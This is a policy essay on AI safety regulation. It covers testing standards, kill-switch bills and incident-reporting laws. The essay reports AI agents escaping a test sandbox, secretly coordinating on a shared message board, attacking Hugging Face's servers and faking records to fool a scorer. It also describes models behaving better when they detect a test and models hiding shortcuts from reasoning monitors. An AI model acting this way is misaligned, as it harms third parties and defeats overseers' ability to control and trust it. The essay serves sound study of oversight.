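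1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86 per cent.

Even that overstates how well step-by-step scoring works, because sometimes no single step looks harmful. An agent might list the files on a computer, read a password in one of them and use it to log in to another company's server. A reviewer who checked each output for defamation, discrimination and 29 other kinds of bad content might find nothing wrong. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during an evaluation through their actions, which a test of content doesn't score.

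TC260 set no test for the larger dangers it warned about in 2024. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard drops the chapter that contained this warning.

The test may last quite well for chatbots, because governments change their lists of forbidden content for political reasons, and a new architecture doesn't alter what counts as defamation. The test will lose value mainly as people use models less to answer questions and more to do work.

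### The EU's open-ended standard

Earlier plans for the EU's Code of Practice included key performance indicators for judging whether a company had met its commitments. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) dropped them in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, sharpened the reporting duties instead, and said not to expect indicators in the final version. Their drafting principles include avoiding unnecessary proxies and metrics. They preferred to point to sources that others keep current, such as incident databases and consensus standards.

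The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has two levels of testing. During development, companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, such as after a certain amount of training compute or when a model gets access to new tools. These can be automated, and the Code's detailed rules on evaluation don't apply to them. Before putting the model on the EU market, a company must make a full assessment, and here the Code asks for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The company must also do open-ended testing to look for behaviour nobody thought to test for. The Code mentions benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task only as examples.

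Appendix 3 of the Code sets conditions for the full assessment. Results must be accurate within the test, give evidence about the model's behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic criminal would, and give it the tools its users are likely to give it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

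The appendix is more specific about the testers and suggests qualifications such as a doctorate or equivalent research experience, authorship of a widely used evaluation, or three years' work in the field. The team should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough computing power, staff and time. The Code treats 20 business days as adequate in most cases. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is similar in risk to one the company has already assessed, or the company looks for evaluators early and can't find qualified ones. If Europe is as short of evaluators as California, companies may often rely on the second exception.

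| Element | China | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions or tasks | A bank the company writes, covering 31 risks | The company's choice, at least "state-of-the-art" |
| Pass mark | 90% | None common to all companies |
| Testers | The company, or a third party it hires | The company and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators |
| Material they work with | The model's unprocessed answers | The model's internals and its least restricted version, as appropriate |
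| When to test again | After important updates | When events undermine the earlier assessment |

### Tests wear out

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, they reported a best score of 8 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2 per cent with access to tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, if a law in early 2025 had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50 per cent, the best models would have crossed that threshold in under two years, though it would have seemed distant when the law was passed.

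Once several models score close to the maximum on a test, it can't show which is the most capable. This could affect even the EU Code, which lets a company skip outside evaluators if it treats a new model as similar in risk to an older one, partly on the evidence that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks. If both models score near the maximum, their scores will be about equal however much the models differ. The Code partly guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be state-of-the-art and that the company know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

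METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had to keep building harder tests. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR expanded the set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer tasks and reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two, so if a legislature wrote today's hardest tasks into a statute, they would be trivially short for the models available two years later.

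The most convenient tests for a regulator are also the easiest to train on. Inspectors want answers they can mark right or wrong, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check each attempt automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's update that call for more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these may stay informative for longer, but the marks depend on expert opinion, so a company that failed one would have good grounds to dispute the result.

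Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task, for comparison with the model, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If the tasks had to be ten times as long a year later, the human attempts would cost ten times as much. A large developer could afford that, but a university group or a new state office probably couldn't.

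### When a model recognises the test

Replacing old questions with new ones doesn't help if a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. To look for this, Anthropic's investigators use interpretability tools during simulated situations to try to read what a model is representing internally. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), relays the company's figures. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

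The model noticed the test in 43 per cent of cases, but it might have behaved just as well in those cases without noticing. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need to know both to estimate from a test score how the model behaves in actual use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. In a setting that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34 per cent of runs. When one added sentence told the model that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence lowered the previous model's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a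 single setting, and the paper describes its findings as very tentative. But if a rule had allowed shortcuts in 10 per cent of runs, that sentence would have turned Fable 5.2's clear failure into a pass. Models would recognise an official test with a published format more easily than almost any other.

Developers concede part of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Those evaluations were testing for something other than misalignment. The open-ended testing that the EU demands can take account of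 such unexpected evidence, whereas a pass rate cannot.

### A floor that officials refresh

Supporters of fixed tests can reply that a test doesn't have to measure everything. A minimum standard would catch careless developers and give inspectors something definite to check, and officials could replace questions that stopped being useful. China's monthly refresh of its test questions is a version of this, and it is a reasonable way to test chatbots for harmful content.

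But refreshing a test also changes what the score means. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Researchers can note such a shift and carry on, but it matters a great deal to a company near a legal pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and a model scores 91 per cent on a bank of questions. Officials then replace a tenth of the bank with harder questions, on which the model scores 70 per cent. Its new score is 0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 70 = 88.9 per cent, so the model fails even though it hasn't changed. Under the Chinese system the company writes the replacements, so they are more likely to raise the score than lower it.

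Officials could reduce the problem by keeping the questions secret and running a few older models on both the old and new versions of the test to see how far to move the pass mark. But they would have to adjust the questions and the pass mark together every few months, which would require a permanent expert office. That office's decisions would affect which models pass far more than any number in a statute.

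The EU's formula has the opposite weakness. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. They define best practice as whatever the developers of these models currently accept as best, so a handful of companies set the baseline. Once those companies accept a new method as best, the requirement rises, because the state of the art must be better than best practice. But a company can't be sure that it complies, and an official who wants to prove a breach has to establish where the forefront lies.

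The Code helps the official a little by requiring companies to justify their choice of method and give their reasons on request. The AI Office can compare these justifications and ask the company with the weakest one to explain itself. This is slower than checking a score against 90 per cent, but a score is only easy to enforce when the company doesn't control the questions, and in China it does. An unwilling company could probably get round either rule, but the EU's can more easily improve as officials learn more, provided the AI Office hires people who can argue with the developers' scientists.

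### What a testing rule can fix for longer

The test questions and the pass mark belong in a document that experts can replace quickly, and that expires on a set date if they don't. Rules about who does the testing can go in the law itself. Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and that definition would still apply if developers built models differently.

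Rules about access go out of date faster if they name specific features of today's models, such as activations and written reasoning. A right to read a model's reasoning will be worth little if later models stop reasoning in legible text. The Code allows for such changes by adding "other technical details". A simpler rule would give outsiders whatever access the company's own testers have. The Code comes close to this because the same access clause applies to both.

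The allowance of 20 business days also depends on the technology. Twenty eight-hour days come to 160 hours. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach 160 hours in about nine months. A person attempting one such task for comparison with the model would then need the entire period. Evaluators could prepare some comparisons in advance, but a rule that allows "enough time for the method" will still make sense after 20 days has become too short.

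A fixed interval between tests has a similar problem, since the time horizon can roughly triple in six months. The Code calls for an updated report every six months on a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. It also requires new assessments after certain events, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. Another such event is a material improvement in evaluation methods, so a company can't keep relying on an old test once the field has found a much better one, even if the Code isn't amended. But the full assessment is mainly a condition of putting a model on the market, and a model that the company keeps for its own staff may get only the lighter evaluations.

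Disclosure lets other people notice when a test is no longer useful. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office all the relevant results, an explanation of how they scored each evaluation, and at least five randomly chosen examples of its inputs and outputs. An official who reads the examples can see whether the tasks have become too easy or whether the model mentions that it is being tested, neither of which shows in a pass rate.

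Outside evaluators also need terms for publishing what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. The EU Code requires companies to pass outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an evaluator has excellent access but a restrictive contract, officials could therefore receive its conclusions but little of the evidence.

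## Mandatory shutdown and other safeguards built into the model

If a test shows that a model is dangerous, somebody has to be able to stop it. The kill switch in SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given developers of the largest models that ability. Ordinary models have no switch inside them, because their weights are just a very large file of numbers. To stop a model, someone has to stop the computers that run it.

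### What the bill required

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to models above the 10^26 threshold and the $100 million cost floor. Before training began, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant halting the model's training, as well as the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control.

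A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy changed in some way other than fine-tuning, such as by giving it new tools. It could also be a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with more operations than that created a new covered model, and whoever did it became the new model's developer. The $10 million condition is odd because companies often adapt a model for far less, and a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 doesn't meet it. Such a copy might still have counted as a derivative, since most are eventually combined with other software, but that reading was open to dispute.

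To comply, a developer would have needed an up-to-date list of the model's copies, a way to stop them even if the model didn't follow instructions, and staff with the authority to use it. The bill didn't specify any of these, and it left the decision to shut down a model to the developer. The developer would have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no state official the power to order a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

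A second duty applied to companies that operate large computing clusters, defined as those able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models. That would have given a second company the means to stop a model if its developer couldn't or wouldn't. The penalty for an operator's first violation was at most $50,000, a tiny fraction of the cluster's price.

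### Hosted models, downloaded weights and agents

The shutdown duty is simplest for a hosted model, which runs on machines the developer owns or rents and which customers reach over the internet. The developer can stop the model for everyone by stopping the programs that answer requests. This does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so the duty would mean the same for a chatbot from 2024 as for a model that nobody has designed yet.

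It is less clear whether a developer controls a copy of its model when a cloud company runs that copy in its own data centres and sells access to it. SB 1047 didn't define "controlled", so a court would have had to decide. The answer would probably have depended on whether the contract let the developer withdraw the model.

Even a developer with complete control over a model may become less willing to shut it down. Turning off a chatbot in 2024 would have annoyed its users. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on a model, turning it off could itself cause serious harm, and the bill required developers to take that into account. The developer could still shut the model down, but only a much worse emergency would justify doing so.

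A shutdown duty is harder to apply to downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall them from other people's computers once it has published them. A duty to stop every copy would in effect have banned publication. SB 1047 avoided that by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, but a company could then have complied by switching off its own servers while everyone else's copies kept running. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, acknowledged the wider problem in September 2026, when he told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas.

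The same limit applies to a stolen model or one that has copied itself to someone else's machines. People would most want to stop these copies, but SB 1047 didn't require anyone to be able to do so. It listed the theft or escape of weights among the safety incidents that developers might have to report within 72 hours.

Agents add another difficulty, because different companies often run different parts of an agent. The model may run on its developer's servers, while a program on a customer's machine sends it requests and carries out its decisions. If the developer cuts off the model, every agent that relies on it stops making decisions, wherever the programs are. But anything the agents have already started continues, such as malware on a hacked server or a scheduled payment. Some programs can also switch to another company's model when the first stops responding.

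If the agents run on a downloaded or stolen copy, stopping them is up to whoever controls the machines, and SB 1047's duty on cluster operators looks like the answer. But the trigger for that duty was an amount of computing suited to training, and running agents takes far less. Imagine 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each runs a model with 800 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, they need

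700 × 50 × 2 × 800 billion = 5.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

That is about 1/1,800 of the capacity of the smallest cluster the bill covered, and the agents would take about 57 years to use 10^26 operations. The operator's duty would probably never have applied to them.

The word "promptly" works rather better for agents. If each of the 700 agents takes one action every ten seconds, an hour's delay allows 252,000 actions. A statutory deadline of one hour might have seemed strict for chatbots, but it would be very lax for these agents. Courts can interpret "promptly" more strictly as models get faster, although a developer can't be sure in advance what a court will accept.

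### The veto and the replies to it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised the bill for choosing models by their cost and training compute, but never mentioned the shutdown duty. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that regulating only the largest could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions. He wrote that any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology.

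Newsom's point about smaller models has held up fairly well, since several leading models were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But SB 53, which he signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the compute threshold he had criticised and dropped the shutdown duty, which his veto message had not objected to.

Others had opposed the bill because they doubted the danger. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in 2024 that its underlying concerns were "hypothetical". After AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that events had proved them wrong. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote his state's first AI safety bill, called the veto a mistake and compared it to waiting for an attack before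 planning a response. Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which its drafters had designed to be updated as threats changed. Two of the eight members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret opposing SB 1047.

Wiener's claim about coverage is plausible, because SB 1047 defined a safety incident broadly enough to include a model acting on its own initiative, if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. But the shutdown duty may not have helped. The agents were working inside OpenAI's own systems, so the company could presumably have stopped them without a law requiring that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, considers it an open question what OpenAI knew and when. Being able to shut a model down doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed a problem, or has noticed and carried on. Calvin's case for SB 1047 rests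 on its audits and on the duty to take further precautions.

### How the idea came back

While SB 53 was going through the legislature in July 2025, a committee proposed a much weaker provision. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but they wouldn't have needed to be able to do so. The public would have learned little about hosted models from this disclosure, since nearly every developer could truthfully answer yes. And because the provision covered only models "under their control", a developer could still have answered yes after publishing a model's weights.

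In July 2026 two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, a power that Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes as limited to certain emergencies. Before the bill, mandatory shutdown seemed to have no future. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June, described it as one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, found little sign of significant support among stakeholders, and noted that it went well beyond anything considered in the negotiations over the EU AI Act.

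In September Newsom took up the idea. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials, among other things, whether the state could require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent organisation continually check that it worked. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed.

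The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California now proposes that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The change from a switch to a protocol is an improvement because a protocol can list the model's copies and the people allowed to act, and a company can revise it when its systems change.

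| Proposal | What the developer would need | Who could decide on a shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | The ability to stop training and every copy it controls | The developer, on conditions it sets itself |
| SB 53, committee draft (July 2025) | Only a statement of whether it can shut down a model it controls | The developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced July 2026) | The ability to throttle, suspend or shut down | The developer or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
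| California's recommendations (November 2026) | Verified protocols for shutting down its models | The developer or, in an emergency, the state |

The two latest proposals both give officials a power that SB 1047 didn't. A good argument for this power is that a company loses money every hour its model is off, so it has a reason to delay a shutdown. But officials may know much less than the company about what the model is doing and who depends on it. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the plans leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The federal bill's options to throttle or suspend a model partly address the worry about disruption, because officials could slow a system down while hospitals found a substitute.

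Much will depend on how legislators define an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous". That wording is broad enough to cover new kinds of harm but also open to misuse. A narrower law might let the state act only after a critical safety incident as SB 53 now defines it. California officials couldn't have used that narrower power during the Hugging Face breach, according to their reading of the definition.

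Neither proposal has become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass his bill before the newly elected members take their seats. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) expects some version of the California proposal to pass, even though AI companies tend to oppose giving the government such a power. He thinks a new act might not take effect until 2028 unless it includes an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

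### Reading a model's reasoning

A legislature could instead require monitoring of a model's written reasoning, to catch problems before anyone needs to shut the model down. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. This works because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right result, and if nothing in training penalises what the model writes along the way, there is little pressure on it to leave out its real plans.

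A developer could break that condition by mistake. For example, it might set a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as faking a test result, and accidentally apply it to the model's written reasoning as well.

A model can avoid a penalty on text that mentions shortcuts either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Both work equally well, and leaving out a sentence is often easier than solving a problem without a shortcut.

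Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts before the mistaken penalty and 100 after it, and a monitor spots every one that appears in the model's reasoning. If 90 appear there before the penalty and 65 afterwards, the monitor misses 10 at first and 35 later. An inspector who knew only the old miss rate would see 65 reports, estimate about 72 shortcuts in total and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

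A law might require every developer to have a second model read all this reasoning and report anything suspicious. The developer in this example could comply fully throughout. The reports would contain fewer problems, and officials would probably take this as good news. The developer would need another way to detect the shortcuts that the reasoning left out, and a law about reading the reasoning wouldn't require one.

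A stricter law could do more damage. If it limited the number of suspicious passages, a company close to the limit would have a reason to penalise them in training, which could teach the model to hide its shortcuts.

Legislators could try to protect the safeguard by forbidding developers to penalise written reasoning. But a developer could still do so by accident, and an outside inspector would need detailed access to the training process to notice. The ban would also tie the law more closely to one way of training models. If developers moved to models that reasoned mostly in internal numbers, a company could obey both the ban and the reading requirement while the monitor had almost nothing to read.

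The numbers in the example are invented, and how much a real model would hide depends on the model and the penalty. A monitor that misses a third of the shortcuts still catches the rest, so companies have good reason to read a model's reasoning while it remains useful. But that doesn't justify writing the practice into a statute that may stand for ten years.

### Outcomes and mechanisms

SB 1047's shutdown duty was a technical specification, but of an outcome: the developer had to be able to stop its own copies of the model, by any method that worked. A duty to read a model's written reasoning specifies a mechanism, which goes out of date much faster. It can fail when developers change their training method, or even when they make a mistake in the existing one. The shutdown duty would survive a complete change of architecture, as long as models ran on computers that somebody could turn off.

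A shutdown rule could also specify a mechanism. A legislature might require developers to train every model to stop when it receives a certain command. This would depend on the model's obedience, and anyone with the weights could try to train the response away. A model that recognised official tests might obey the command in a test and ignore it elsewhere. Khanna's alternative to SB 1047 carries a similar risk. He told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. An institute could revise its rules as methods changed, but a statute that named reinforcement learning would no longer cover the same behaviour once developers produced it by other means.

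Supporters of requiring specific mechanisms can fairly argue that inspectors need something definite to check. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a monitor is running, while a company's promise that it could stop its models may be empty. For shutdown, though, inspectors can reasonably test the outcome itself. They can pick some of the developer's running copies without warning, ask staff to stop them, and time how long it takes. Limiting the drill to a small part of the system would avoid disrupting most customers, and if the method worked by cutting off the model's computers, it wouldn't require the model's cooperation.

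A drill can't prove that the developer's list of copies is complete, and it covers only machines the developer can reach. "Controls" is therefore the word in a shutdown law most likely to go out of date first. A statute could delay that by defining the word to include every copy that a developer runs, pays someone else to run or has a contractual right to withdraw. That definition still wouldn't cover published or stolen weights. If those come to account for most of the dangerous copies, a developer could pass every drill while most of the dangerous copies kept running.

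## Incident reporting deadlines and the Hugging Face breach

Officials can't order a shutdown, or learn much from a failure, until somebody tells them that a model has done something dangerous. All four laws require the developer to report this, with deadlines that range from 24 hours to 15 days.

### Four sets of deadlines

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
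| California SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights under EU law | 15 days |

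*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is the source for the New York and Illinois dates and deadlines, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the European tiers. California's deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, while the Code's run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. California's 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority, and its 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services.

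The European deadlines don't strictly follow severity. A cyberattack must be reported within five days and a death within ten, probably because defenders can still contain an attack if they hear of it early, while establishing that a model helped cause a death takes longer.

The rules differ more in what a report must contain. In California, a developer can comply with a few sentences giving the date of the incident, what happened, why the incident qualifies and whether it arose from internal use. If the developer learns more, it can choose to send an amended report. The Code lists nine items. Seven go into the first report, including the harm, its victims and the chain of events that led to it. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

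California's reports are also confidential. AGORA's copy of SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's.

### What California counts as an incident

These deadlines matter only if an event counts as a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

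1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

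New York and Illinois define the term exactly as California does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), so any gap in California's definition is in all three laws.

The first category already looks strange. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft under that category until somebody got hurt.

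### What OpenAI's models did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software by exploiting a specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments whose only route to the open internet was an internal service that fetched software packages.

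The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers, partly with stolen credentials. The California Assembly briefing *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

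Hugging Face found the intruders and shut them out, and it announced the breach on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

Much of the detail came five weeks later, after OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had built a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 later joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research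 model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The investigation also changed the apparent motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving them a pass. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Many of them had a task that can't be done with the specified flaw, as ExploitGym's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks. The agents joined in the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

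OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used improvised message boards in training since May. It also excluded its safeguards and its own investigation from the inquiry. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and warn that these agents probably made errors nobody caught.

### Three categories that don't fit

There were no reports of deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third categories. The third comes much closer to fitting because it covers loss of control. SB 53 doesn't define that term, but it is hard to think of a clearer example than hundreds of agents breaking out of a test and attacking a third party's servers for several days.

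The breach did too little harm to fall in the second category. It involved two of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, an autonomous cyberattack and evading the developer's control, but not harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts intangible property, so damage to data could count towards the $1 billion, but Arnold and Llerena describe the actual monetary harm as limited.

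### The argument over the fourth

That leaves deception, on which accounts of the law differ. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to KQED, the breach wasn't reportable because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

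KQED reads the exclusion too broadly. It appears only in the fourth category and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get round its controls. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and its instructions limited agents to the specified flaw. A company's lawyer could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit attacks on security controls of every kind, but that goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

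Arnold and Llerena agree that the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Writing in July, they thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest requirement to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk. A single breach with limited damage falls far short of 50 deaths, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could count as an increase in risk. They concluded that it was unclear whether the state laws covered the event.

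The August report supplied some of the missing facts.

| What the fourth category requires | Known in July | Added in August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents broke out, but nobody outside knew if they hid it | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions |
| Used to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got past the block on internet access | Agents also got round their isolation from one another |
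| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test was of hacking | The instructions ruled out other methods |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | One breach with limited damage | Hundreds of agents reached goals together that one agent probably couldn't have reached alone |

The faked records support the case for coverage but don't settle it. The agents were trying to make it look as if they had solved their tasks properly. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering concerned the automatic scorer, not people. The fakes the investigators found were small trials. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check.

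An employee who falsifies a logbook to fool the auditing software has still deceived the employer. By the same reasoning, the scorer would be part of OpenAI's monitoring. On a stricter reading, deception counts only if it is the means of getting around a control. The agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, and the faked records didn't help them get past any control because nobody was relying on those records.

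The last requirement is still the weakest. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot", which is some evidence that it revealed a larger danger than people had assumed. But SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase. After August, OpenAI could reasonably have filed a report under the fourth category or argued that it didn't need to. Newsom's office evidently still saw a gap in September, when it asked for a definition that would cover such incidents.

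The bigger problem is that a reporting duty is supposed to start an inquiry, but under the fourth category, a developer may have to finish one before it knows whether the duty applies. Finding out how much the agents had faked took six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

### Out of date, or too narrow from the start?

Technical change may explain part of the failure. One of the legislature's findings in SB 53 describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but most of the agents in this breach were copies of a model that OpenAI never deployed. The exclusion for evaluations also rests on an older assumption that tests are contained, so a model can misbehave in one without hurting anyone. That assumption no longer holds, because models can now break out of their tests.

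But neither point explains why the breach fell outside the law. The reporting duty applies to every frontier model, released or not, and the official form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Rewriting the law around unreleased models would not have changed OpenAI's position if the injury conditions had stayed. Deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the third category would have been enough to make the breach reportable.

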